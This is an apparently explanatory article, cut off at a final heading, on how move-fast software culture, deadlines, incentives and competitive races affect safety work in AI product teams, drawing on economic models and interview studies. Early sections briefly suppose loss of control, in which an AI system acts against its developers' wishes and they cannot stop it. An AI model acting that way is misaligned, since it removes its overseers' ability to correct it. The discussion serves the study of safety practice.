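# Move-fast software culture and safety inside AI product teams

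## What moving fast means in software, and what designing for safety would require

Move-fast culture rewards frequent releases and accepts faults that engineers can repair afterwards. It developed in software and web companies from the 1990s onwards, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies inherited it along with many of the industry's people, tools and job titles. Critics object that it pushes safety work to the end of a project, when little can be changed. Defenders reply that nobody can foresee how a new product will fail, so the quickest way to learn is to let people use it. The practical question is whether safety can be a design principle in an AI team, shaping what the team builds and when it ships, or whether it has to remain a set of checks on a finished product.

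In this debate, "safety" covers bias, such as a recruitment tool that ranks women below equally qualified men, and privacy failures, such as a chatbot that reveals someone's private data. It also covers catastrophic misuse, such as a model that helps a user build a weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Companies usually call their work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of AI products responsible AI (RAI), and most studies of practitioners concern bias and privacy. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Their search terms included "safety" and "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), but the tasks that came up most often were fairness testing, making models explainable,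 and documentation. Findings about bias may well apply to catastrophic risk too, since the managers and deadlines are often the same, but this is an inference.

### Where the habit came from

The programmer Eric Raymond popularised the slogan "release early, release often". In *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond (1997) wanted to explain why Linux, an operating system that volunteers built over the internet, had so few bugs even though its lead programmer, Linus Torvalds, sometimes released more than one new version a day. Most developers, including Raymond, had believed that buggy early versions would exhaust users' patience, and that developers should release large programs every six months or less often and debug hard in between. Torvalds treated users as co-developers. Raymond argued that with enough of them looking, someone soon notices almost any problem and someone else sees the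 fix. Developers who release often also have less to lose when a release goes wrong.

Raymond acknowledged that this approach produced unstable code and might wear users out if a serious bug proved intractable. But these users were volunteers, interested enough to try the software and report on it, and anyone who disliked the risk could stay on a version marked "stable". The people who later adopted the slogan mostly worked on products whose customers had no such choice.

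Start-up companies then added a commercial reason for haste. In *What is an MVP?*, the entrepreneur Ries defined the minimum viable product as the version that lets a team learn the most about its customers with the least effort. Ries had spent almost five years at one company before it launched anything. At the next, the online chat company IMVU, the first version took six months, and Ries still regretted spending two weeks on a feature that nobody wanted. Founders who follow the advice should expect a product about one-eighth as robust as they would like, according to Stanford eCorner's summary of a talk by Ries, *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2009). The method guards against wasted work, but its definition of a minimum viable product does not address harm to customers or to people who never chose the product.

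IMVU also helped to make continuous deployment famous. Savor, Douglas and colleagues (2016) describe this as releasing many small updates, from tens to thousands a day, and list Amazon, Google and Netflix among the firms that adopted it. IMVU released about fifty a day. Its automatic tests took nine minutes across 30 to 40 machines and the release took another six, according to IMVU engineer Timothy Fitz, quoted in DevelopSense's *50 Deployments A Day and The Perpetual Beta* (2009). Most of the time between finishing a change and releasing it was spent checking that it was "non-harmful to the business", as Ries put it in a talk from Stanford eCorner (2024). Fitz later conceded to a critic, in a reply that DevelopSense printed, that the method stops new code from breaking old features but does not by itself produce good software.

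Facebook gave the habit its best-known name. Fortune (2012) reported that posters all over Facebook's campus that year read "move fast" and "break things". Zuckerberg, the company's founder, told investors in *Facebook IPO* (2012) that a company that never breaks anything is probably moving too slowly, and that growing companies tend to fear making mistakes more than losing opportunities through delay. *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, a later defence from inside the company, compares following the motto to climbing down from a low hill to reach a higher one. On that reading, "break things" was a warning against complacency, and the thing at risk was Facebook's own success.

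Zuckerberg dropped the motto at a developer conference in April 2014. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, he told the audience that stopping to fix bugs had slowed the company more than tolerating them had sped it up, and that the new motto was "move fast with stable infra" (infrastructure). *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* (Hoffmann, 2014) noted that the change was made for efficiency. The company kept moving fast after it dropped the motto, and has released its web code continuously since 2017, according to Meta's own *Scaling Releases*.

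### When repairing afterwards is good enough

Facebook's engineers were much more careful than the company's posters urging them to move fast suggested. *Development and Deployment at Facebook*, by Feitelson, Frachtenberg and Beck, describes their routine in the early 2010s. A second engineer reviewed every line of code. New code then went through tens of thousands of automated tests and out to Facebook's own employees, then to a few thousand machines that served a small fraction of the public, and finally to everyone. Engineers watched the site for problems and could switch off a single feature or restore the previous version. Everyone who had contributed code had to be online during its release.

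Such a routine works when somebody notices a fault soon, the fault does little damage in the meantime, and undoing the change puts things right. Facebook slowed down where one of these conditions failed. A phone app is hard to take back once people have installed it. *Continuous Deployment of Mobile Software at Facebook* (Rossi, Shibley and colleagues, 2016) reports that each new iPhone version therefore spent five days in repair and three more under a freeze, when the release team accepted only fixes for problems serious enough to block the launch. Code that touched privacy had to meet a higher standard. Some faults were hard to see even on a closely watched website. Feitelson and colleagues give the example of a small error in the formula that ranks news stories, which would crash nothing and might escape notice.

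Many AI faults can be noticed and reversed quickly, as in other software. If a chatbot starts refusing harmless questions, users complain within hours, and the company that hosts the model can restore yesterday's version. Bias in a lending model is harder to notice, because each applicant sees only one decision and the pattern is visible only to someone who compares groups of applicants. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, developers sometimes discovered bias "by happenstance", and others acted only after outsiders had reported it.

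Repairing a model also cannot undo some of the harm it has already done. If a model gives real help with a cyberattack even once, the repair comes too late for that victim. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy and modify them, and nobody can recall the copies. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, may send money or delete records, and going back to the earlier model does not recover them. Loss of control would be the extreme case, because the people responsible for the repair would no longer be able to make it.

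### Iterative deployment

AI companies' version of early release is iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use. OpenAI, the company that made ChatGPT, argues for it in *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at all intellectual work, to arrive in one jump. On that view, it made sense to treat early systems with more caution than their power seemed to justify, and OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, releasing each system helps the company learn about real misuse and gives society time to adapt.

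This is a more careful doctrine than "break things". OpenAI also commits to tests before release and to several layers of defence, and it accepts that the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits, in which case it might restrict the model to trusted users or controlled settings. The argument depends on early failures being small and on each system resembling the last one closely enough for its lessons to carry over. OpenAI itself calls such lessons "useful but not definitive".

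The burden of proof is also in dispute. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post tilts the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If the evidence comes mainly from use, the strongest case for holding a model back may exist only after people have been using it. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026, arguing that trial and error no longer suits such capable systems.

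### How an AI product reaches its users

The steps between a model and its users differ from company to company, but the usual order is as follows.

An AI product begins with a model. A few large developers train their own, with researchers and engineers who answer to a head of research. Most product teams choose a model someone else trained and perhaps adjust it. They inherit decisions about training data and behaviour that they had no part in and often cannot inspect.

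The next stage, product design, is the responsibility of the product manager, who decides what the team builds and is answerable for shipping it. Engineers normally report to an engineering manager, and both managers answer to whoever runs the product line. Decisions at this stage determine much of the risk, though they may not look like safety decisions. They include whether the system can spend money without asking, whether it remembers what users tell it, and whether children can open an account.

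Safety testing happens after development or alongside it. Large developers have specialist teams for it and bring in outside experts. In a small company, the people who built a feature may be the only ones who test it. OpenAI says it runs evaluations throughout training and deployment, and tests individual components as well as the whole system. The leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards required when tests find a given level of capability.

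The results go to a launch review. Where the review is a real launch gate, the product must pass it before release, and someone there can reject it. Legal, privacy, security and safety staff usually give their views, but the head of the product, a separate committee or the chief executive may make the decision. OpenAI mentions deployment criteria in its post but not who signs off.

Developers normally release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Safety staff write most of the card from the testers' results, often in the last days before launch. Teams that build on another company's model tend to keep internal records instead. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners struggle to keep such documents up to date while models change quickly, and that it is often unclear who is responsible for them.

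After launch, engineers and abuse specialists monitor how people use the product, block misuse and handle complaints. They may report to an operations manager or to the product line. Iterative deployment serves its purpose only if their findings reach the designers.

Reporting lines matter most when two of these people disagree. If a safety tester's budget and promotion depend on the head of the product, the tester has to argue with their own boss. A tester with a separate chain of command can take the disagreement to someone more senior, but the first person above both sides may be the chief executive, who also answers to the board for revenue.

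### Four tests of a design principle

A company's safety culture is its shared habits for handling risk when safety conflicts with other goals. Outsiders can rarely see those habits directly, and two companies with nearly identical safety frameworks may behave quite differently in the week before a launch. The four tests below are ways to find signs of those habits in a team's work. They are this reference's own working tests, not an industry standard.

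1. **The team writes its safety requirements before building starts, and they can change the design.** The evidence to look for is a feature that came out differently because of a requirement, for instance a shopping agent that must ask before it pays. A requirement that has never altered anything is probably paperwork.

2. **Time and staff for safety work survive when the schedule slips.** Almost any team can pass while it is on schedule. The test bites when a model arrives three weeks late, the launch date stays where it was, and the only step left to shorten is testing.

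3. **Someone outside the product line can delay a release.** Software companies already accept this for reliability. Facebook had three release engineers for about 1,000 developers, and they could keep code out of a release. Some firms also use error budgets, which halt new releases once a service has failed more than an agreed amount. Whether anyone holds the same power over harm to people is another matter. Counting vetoes settles little: Rossi and colleagues found one halted iPhone release in nine months, and a figure like that could come from good engineering or from timid reviewers.

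4. **Pay and promotion reward finding and fixing risks.** Launches are easy to count at an annual review and accidents that never happened are not, so a company has to go out of its way here. A few have begun to. In some of the recent studies in Deng and colleagues' review, good documentation for the continuing evaluation of models counted towards practitioners' performance targets.

A team can pass one test and fail another. Perhaps most often, it gives a reviewer a firm veto at the end of a project but leaves safety out of the original plan. The reviewer can delay the product or let it through, but by then it costs too much to build a different one.

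## Why deadlines and rewards push safety work to the end: the theory

Suppose a team has 12 weeks to launch an AI product, and plans to build for eight weeks and test for four. If building takes three extra weeks and the launch date cannot move, only one week remains for testing. A 37.5% overrun in building time has cut testing time by 75%, although nobody decided that testing mattered less. The remaining week is also less useful than it looks, because engineers have almost no time to repair a serious fault found three days before launch.

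As early as 1975, Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* warned that testing is usually the most badly scheduled part of programming. Few of the projects Brooks examined had allowed half their schedule for testing, but most ended up spending half on it, and many were on time until system testing began. Brooks's rule was to give a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing, so a 12-week project would have four weeks of planning, two of coding and six of testing.

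Hiring more people seldom makes up for lost time. Newcomers need training from the people who already know the work, and the number of pairs who may have to coordinate grows as n(n − 1)/2, so a team that expands from three people to nine goes from three pairs to 36. The manager's remaining options are to extend the deadline or build a smaller product. If the manager does neither, the task will, in Brooks's words, "get silently trimmed by hasty design and incomplete testing".

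By this arithmetic, whatever work a team leaves until last is at risk. A safety requirement that changed the design in week one has already had its effect by week eleven. The arithmetic does not explain why the people on the team don't defend the weeks set aside for testing, or why the company doesn't move the deadline.

Managers often add slack to their estimates to protect quality. *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) models developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers, and finds that slack does not always stop them from taking shortcuts. Jones, on the blog The Shape of Code, explains the model as a prisoner's dilemma between two developers. A developer who asks for more time immediately looks less worthy of promotion, while poor work may or may not cause trouble for the project later. Each is therefore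 tempted to cut corners, even when both would be better off if neither did.

### What an employer can afford to reward

How strongly should pay depend on results? The usual economic analysis begins with one worker and one task, and an employer who pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use, if each extra unit of effort brings the employer one unit of value, the best bonus rate is

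b = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

Here b is the worker's share of each extra unit of measured output, and r is the worker's aversion to risk. c is how steeply the burden of effort rises as the worker does more, so when c is high, a bonus draws out little extra work. The variance σ² is how much luck and poor measurement make recorded results differ from effort.

A worker on bonus b increases their effort until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra work, which happens at an effort of b/c. A higher bonus therefore brings more effort, but it also makes pay riskier, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk. The formula gives the best b, at which these two effects of a small increase cancel out.

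Shipping is easy to measure, so r·c·σ² might be 0.25, which gives b = 1/1.25 = 0.8. Safety is much harder to measure, since even an accident may have been bad luck, so r·c·σ² might be 9, which gives b = 1/10 = 0.1. These numbers are only illustrations. In this simple version, b is also the worker's effort as a share of what would be ideal under perfect measurement, so the employer gets 80% of the ideal effort on shipping and 10% on safety.

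That result assumes a separate worker for each task. If one engineer does both and finds an hour of either equally tiring, even the 10% disappears. An hour of shipping earns eight times as much as an hour of safety work, so the engineer ships all day. Promoting people for launches has the same effect as a cash bonus.

Such a worker will divide their time only if an extra hour on either task pays the same. If nobody can measure safety, it can't earn a bonus, so shipping can't earn one either if the worker is to do both. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the unmeasured work is essential to the result, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Their example is a home builder whose client can easily check whether the work is finished on time but not whether it was done carefully. People on a fixed wage still work in this model because it assumes that they enjoy work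 up to a point and, within that limit, will divide their time as the employer asks.

Engineers are rarely so indifferent between tasks, and Holmstrom and Milgrom give a more general formula for milder cases. Suppose safety is impossible to measure but worth as much as shipping, and effort on either task makes the other harder, but only half as much as it makes further effort on the same task harder. The best bonus for shipping then falls from 0.8 to about 0.42. If effort on either task instead makes the other easier to the same degree, the best bonus rises to about 1.26. The employer pays more than the shipping is worth because the bonus now encourages safety work too. This could well happen in software, where engineers with good automated tests can release more often and with less fear. Much of the argument over moving fast depends on which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

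Where the tasks do compete, an employer can weaken the reward for shipping and accept slower launches, or split the tasks between people. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, the best division gives the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong bonuses, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker ones. An employer who cannot measure care can instead restrict the activities that compete with it. A launch gate similarly blocks a release until the tests are complete.

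Splitting shipping and safety into separate jobs works better for testing than for design. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that quality and output "cannot always be separated". When an engineer decides whether a shopping agent must ask before it pays, that one decision shapes both the feature and its safety. Even if the company hires a separate team of testers on flat salaries, the engineer will still make that decision with a shipping bonus in mind. If safety is to shape the product from the start, weaker shipping rewards look like the more promising remedy.

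### Why the date does not move

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a reason why a company might not give the testers their three weeks back, even though it could. In the paper's model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much the team minds losing.

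In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/μ. Winning is worth s·e more than losing, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. Lowering safety also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(e·n). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if μ is at least e·n.

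With μ and e both equal to 1, that gives a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. At the original settings, the risk rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five if teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay in front, and a team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks. But extra teams can lower the risk when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak team that took risks is less likely to win.

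These percentages follow from the chosen settings and are not forecasts. The model also assumes a single race with a single winner and no chance to repair anything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two profit-seeking firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would end both firms' profits, and it can happen whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. When that danger is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, and a leader does better to pause until safety catches up. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain.

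Hidden progress makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival can respond. Their contest is long, so firms that can see each other's progress can check that the other has slowed down. Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance safest because they modelled a single race, in which a leader who knows the gap can work out how much safety to sacrifice. Theorists also disagree about whether a shared danger restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. Its setting is a geopolitical contest in which coming second can look intolerable, which may describe governments better than two firms selling chatbots.

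*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the effect. It assumes that three racing companies take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, so only the comparisons with this baseline are results. Under a common limit on research, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If the companies kept racing but each had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety research, the chance would fall only to about 54%. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than the common limit would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

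People seem to behave in roughly this way when they play such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that losing players turned to unsafe choices. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race of this kind, in which a safe move takes a company one step forward at a cost, and an unsafe move takes it one and a half steps but raises its risk of a setback. A product team three weeks behind schedule is in much the same position as a losing player, but a game with small stakes is weak evidence of how managers behave.

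### Drifting towards the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen thought that organisations could become dangerous without anyone choosing speed over safety. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures work as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, an unbearable workload, and the edge of safe operation. Managers press for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. People constantly try small variations in how they work and keep the ones that help. Both pressures move work away from economic failure and unbearable workload, and so towards the edge of safe operation.

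The edge of safe operation is hard to see in any system with several layers of defence. An AI company might test a model before release, filter its answers and monitor its users. If the testers drop one test in a busy month, the filters will probably catch whatever slips through, and nothing happens. Another team, trusting the tests, might loosen the filters to reduce complaints. Each decision is safe only while the other layer works, and neither team can see the whole system. Rasmussen found this pattern behind the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in separate departments and firms had each made sensible savings. He thought that preventing the final mistake would not have helped much, because some other ordinary mistake would have set off the accident later. The process resembles normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a warning sign as normal because no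 disaster has yet followed it.

Rasmussen doubted some popular remedies because a safety campaign pushes people back from the edge of safe operation only while it lasts, and people tend to use up any extra margin designers give them. He preferred to make the edge visible and let staff learn to work near it. For an AI team, that could mean listing the tests required before any model ships and showing the list to everyone whose decisions affect those tests.

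*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the account into a computer simulation, which drifted towards danger much as Rasmussen described. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but not that companies behave this way. The theory is also too easy to confirm after an accident, because any company that has had one must by definition have crossed the edge. A fairer test would define the edge in advance and see whether releases creep towards it when deadlines tighten.

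### The case for learning through release

The 12-week plan at the start assumed one big launch, with all the testing at the end. Defenders of frequent releases would say this is the mistake. If a team releases every two weeks, a late feature can wait for the next release, so there is less reason to skip the tests. When something breaks, engineers have a few recent changes to search through instead of three months' worth. According to DX's *Time Pressure in Software Development*, which summarises a review of the research, studies report the effects of time pressure most often in quality assurance, perhaps because testing traditionally comes last. A team that tests throughout development may avoid much of that pressure.

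Pressure may even help. *Dynamics of Agile Software Development* looks at teams that work in short cycles, typically 20 working days, and argues that long cycles can hurt projects by leaving teams too inactive. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) reports a surprising result from Austin's model, that tighter schedules can improve quality. One possible reason is that when everyone misses deadlines, asking for more time no longer counts against anyone.

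The strongest part of the case is that testing cannot find every problem. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing one, whereas a million conversations with the public would produce about ten. Users will also try things that no tester imagined, so longer testing cannot fully replace public use. Rasmussen partly supports this case, arguing that fixed plans cope only with predicted disturbances and that organisations in fast-changing conditions need constant feedback.

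But he also warned that no control system performs better than its means of measurement. The company learns from ten dangerous answers only if somebody recognises them. Ten users will also have received those answers, and if they were working instructions for a weapon, no later fix can take them back. A very small first release would make that less likely but would not rule it out.

Defenders add that the market punishes carelessness. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, include this in a race model where teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team that is found out earns nothing. For example, if two safe teams split a market worth 100 and each spends 5 on precautions, each keeps 45. If one team drops its precautions and moves 50% faster, it earns 60 unless customers find out. Leaving aside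 any prize for finishing first, dropping precautions is no longer profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 25%.

That figure is encouraging for faults that customers can see, but the chance of discovery may be far lower for a biased lending model. Liability law also penalizes companies for harming people who are not customers, but it works only if victims can trace the harm and the company can pay for it, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Inside the company, employees have much less reason than owners to look after customers' goodwill, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as an asset. For example, an engineer who receives a launch bonus in March loses little if a scandal breaks the following year.

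### Observations that would favour each side

Late projects are a good place to test the theory. If managers usually keep the date and the features and shorten the testing, the critics of moving fast have the better account. If they usually drop features or wait for the next release, the pressure on testing is much weaker than the 12-week example suggests. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that engineers will spend more time on safety if their company stops rewarding launches. If they do not, something other than pay was holding them back.

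If a company is learning through release, there should be evidence of that too. When it begins to release more often, total harm to users should fall and faults should be repaired sooner. Harm per release would be a misleading measure, because each release is now smaller and the figure could fall even if total harm did not. Faults found in use should also change the requirements for the next product. If engineers keep patching the same kind of fault, the company isn't learning much from the feedback.

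## What people inside technology companies report: interview studies

People working on a project know what happens to testing when it runs late, and researchers have been asking them about it since about 2019. Deng and colleagues compiled a review of this research, published in August 2026. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched the main computer science databases and several in other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The search ended in August 2025 and produced a final set of 161 peer-reviewed papers, including two from 2019, 21 from 2022 and 49 from 2024.

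Most of this research relies on interviews, which feature in 106 of the papers, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28 papers and workshops in 26, and only two papers ran controlled experiments. Interviewees can report that a bias test got one week instead of four, but they can't establish whether the longer test would have made the product safer.

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies rank responsible AI below other AI development. Researchers who look for this complaint usually find it, but the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. It counts papers rather than companies, many of the researchers set out to ask about obstacles, and later researchers had read the earlier papers.

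### Better procedures, same priorities

In interview studies published from 2019 to 2022, many developers said they had never thought of fairness as relevant to their jobs, and a few believed their work raised no ethical issues. Some organisations told staff to respond to public disasters rather than look for harmful bias.

Deng and colleagues found different practices from about 2023 onward. Companies had created jobs for responsible AI engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Many had turned voluntary principles into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and some leading firms required AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before deployment. Some developers now routinely did fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. Before 2022, few practitioners knew of the free software for it, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn,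 but many now use it in their daily work. Several recent studies describe teams that look for bias in the training data while they are still deciding what problem the system should solve, which is early enough to change the design.

Some of the apparent change between early and late papers may arise because the people interviewed were different. Once companies had created responsible AI jobs, researchers could recruit the people who held them, and those people naturally describe established procedures. A study by Vaast, included in the review, avoids this problem by returning in 2023 to the same 26 practitioners who had given interviews in 2020. They thought that attitudes had shifted and that people now treated AI ethics as an important issue, although this is still only their impression.

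The barriers persist. Responsible AI teams are short of staff, and managers assign engineers to building models first. The people who remain do work outside their job descriptions to keep the effort going, which is a major cause of burnout according to many studies. They usually have to fit into a product team's timetable and budget, so they run superficial bias checks when they could have done deeper ones. Leaders often object when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said that colleagues had given up on responsible AI and moved to better-resourced work.

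Testing for bias is harder at start-ups. Their staff recognise its value, but a company that may run out of money in a few months has little time for it and usually has no specialist team.

More than 120 of the papers also describe a lack of expertise, which extra time alone would not fix. Some practitioners deleted the column recording people's sex and assumed they had dealt with sex discrimination, although other data can reveal a person's sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them and picked results that made the model look fair. Teams that make these mistakes could still complete all their paperwork and pass a launch review.

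A company can adopt new procedures without changing its priorities. It can hire specialists, write policies and buy tools but let none of them delay a product. The use of outside testers fits this pattern. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly ask users to help find faults, but typically after the core features are final.

### Advice without authority

Staff described weak decision-making before most of these procedures existed. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024), Rakova and colleagues found in 2021 that nobody was clearly accountable for decisions about responsible AI, and that companies chose which problems to work on haphazardly, usually in reaction to events.

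*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on ethics or responsible AI at technology companies with between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. Most of these ethics workers found product teams friendly. Engineers and product managers told them they would be glad to help, but they weren't required to, and they ultimately prioritized the launch.

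Product teams often consulted the ethics workers after training a model and shortly before its planned release. By then, teams had to rush to act on a serious recommendation, if they had time to act on it at all. Interviewees who had joined a project at the idea stage had much better experiences, because their suggestions could still change its direction. One, who had a background in philosophy, thought early involvement would remove most of the anger that late advice caused, and wondered why teams came to ethics review so late.

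Some ethics workers asked management to postpone a launch so they could fix a problem, and the manager in charge refused, according to *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article from Stanford HAI, which helped fund the study. A former engineer told Ali and colleagues that no vice-president would stand up for the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

So they relied on persuasion. One found out before a meeting who had the most influence in the team and made sure that person came. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. They had to remind engineers about unfinished work, but not too often. This worked with sympathetic teams but not with others, so whether a product got a proper review depended partly on who was building it.

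Two ordinary features of fast-moving companies, numerical targets and constant reorganisation, made persuasion harder. Teams worked towards targets such as revenue or monthly users, and anyone proposing to slow a product down had to show that the company would lose more money by not doing so. An intern whose job was to find such proof never saw any that was strong enough. The same intern had three bosses in three months, and each reorganisation could break up the relationships that ethics workers depended on.

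The interviewees also worried about their own careers. One had started the AI ethics work at his company and left because, if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would have to expose it himself with no protection. Ali and colleagues found that the pressure was greatest for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work and the most vulnerable when they objected.

A director at a large company told the researchers that he had never consulted its fairness team and saw no need to, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias several times. Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. The sample is very small, but a team can't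 have much influence on product managers' plans if they have never heard of it.

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. At the companies with more advanced procedures, products passed through several checkpoints, and named people had to approve each stage. Senior leaders read the documents closely enough to ask whether a team had cherry-picked its data. Reviewers required essential changes before release and let less urgent ones wait. Because product teams expected the review, they had to think about possible harms in advance.

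Such procedures did not always give the specialists much power. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures joined a high-priority project three months before launch, and remembered the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The ethics staff in the study had far more say over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Adding a fairness measure doesn't disrupt a product team's work, but a fix may mean dropping a feature or taking another month. Product teams therefore tended to choose quick patches. One company added a list of forbidden words or topics before a set of public demonstrations, and the list broke some of its other systems.

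Four of the 26 interviewees described product teams that made decisions about ethics without consulting the ethics staff. Sometimes the teams were disorganised, and sometimes they resented being told what was right for their own platform. The ethics staff then had to repair or replace some of the solutions. Another interviewee, whose team tried to track launch schedules, said release dates were sometimes secret. Companies may keep dates secret because they fear competitors or leaks, but the ethics staff lose preparation time whatever the reason. These accounts show that such things happen, but they come from too few people to show how often.

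Not everyone in the study objected to the pace. Some interviewees thought that a company cannot foresee every problem with a new product and has to learn from how people use it. One approved of calling a product experimental, because the label made it easier to release and users would expect mistakes. Another was frustrated when product teams compromised on ethics to move faster, but still thought product managers should make the final decision, since a model also has to be useful and affordable. The argument for learning through release deserves more weight coming from people whose job is to consider potential harms.

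But releasing a product isn't always necessary to discover its faults. Two interviewees in the same study, who worked on generative AI (the kind that produces text or images), said that some problems that dominated the news after a launch were already known inside the company, and nobody had made fixing them a priority.

### The product manager's side

Ethics workers usually describe the product manager as the person who decides, and so did the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewing 25 and surveying 303 people in product-related jobs.

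The managers did not think they had that much power. They saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set, and some assumed that another team had already dealt with safety. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved a tool before it reached him. If engineers wait for the product manager, and the product manager waits for someone higher up, a risk can get past several people without any of them deciding what to do about it.

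The clearest statement about rewards comes from a single interviewee, a manager who said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The manager complained that the company stopped people from shipping AI features but didn't tell them how to proceed, which left a manager who wanted a promotion stuck. This was not a call for fewer checks. Several other interviewees described a conflict between quick, measurable results and harms that might appear later. The incentive model in the previous section would predict this, but one quotation is not evidence of how common the problem is.

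In the survey, 77% of respondents said a lack of clarity about what responsibility means made it hard to use generative AI responsibly, 46% chose a lack of resources or tools, and 37% chose a lack of incentives. (27% chose "none", so some must have chosen both "none" and a lack of clarity.) Confusion seems to be a more common problem than a lack of incentives, though people may just be more willing to admit to it. If so, a company that changed its bonuses without defining acceptable risk would leave many of its managers as unsure as before.

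About 80% of respondents had taken at least one responsible step, but mostly steps that required little effort. Nearly half had considered and protected data privacy, which a manager can do alone. A quarter had audited an AI tool, and only 14% had deliberately tried to make one misbehave. These figures are low partly because the survey was open to people who merely used a chatbot at work. Clear incentives were associated with the steps that required more effort, such as audits and tests for bias, but not with protecting privacy or making systems more transparent. A possible explanation is that people will do small things out of conscience but need the company's support for large ones.

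Smith and colleagues also write that the right conditions make some practices up to 14 times more likely. That number is an odds ratio, and reading it as a ratio of probabilities exaggerates the difference. If 5% of people at companies without a generative AI policy run adversarial tests, an odds ratio of 14.4 implies that about 43% do at companies with a policy, which is slightly less than nine times the share. The association also doesn't show that writing a policy leads to testing, because a company worried about misuse may well write a policy and hire testers for the same reason.

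According to Stanford HAI, some of the people Ali interviewed suggested a bonus for teams that make their product less biased or cancel one with a serious problem. Paying a team for cancelling a product would be unusual, and it would test whether a company's leaders mean what they say.

### What persuades leaders to pay

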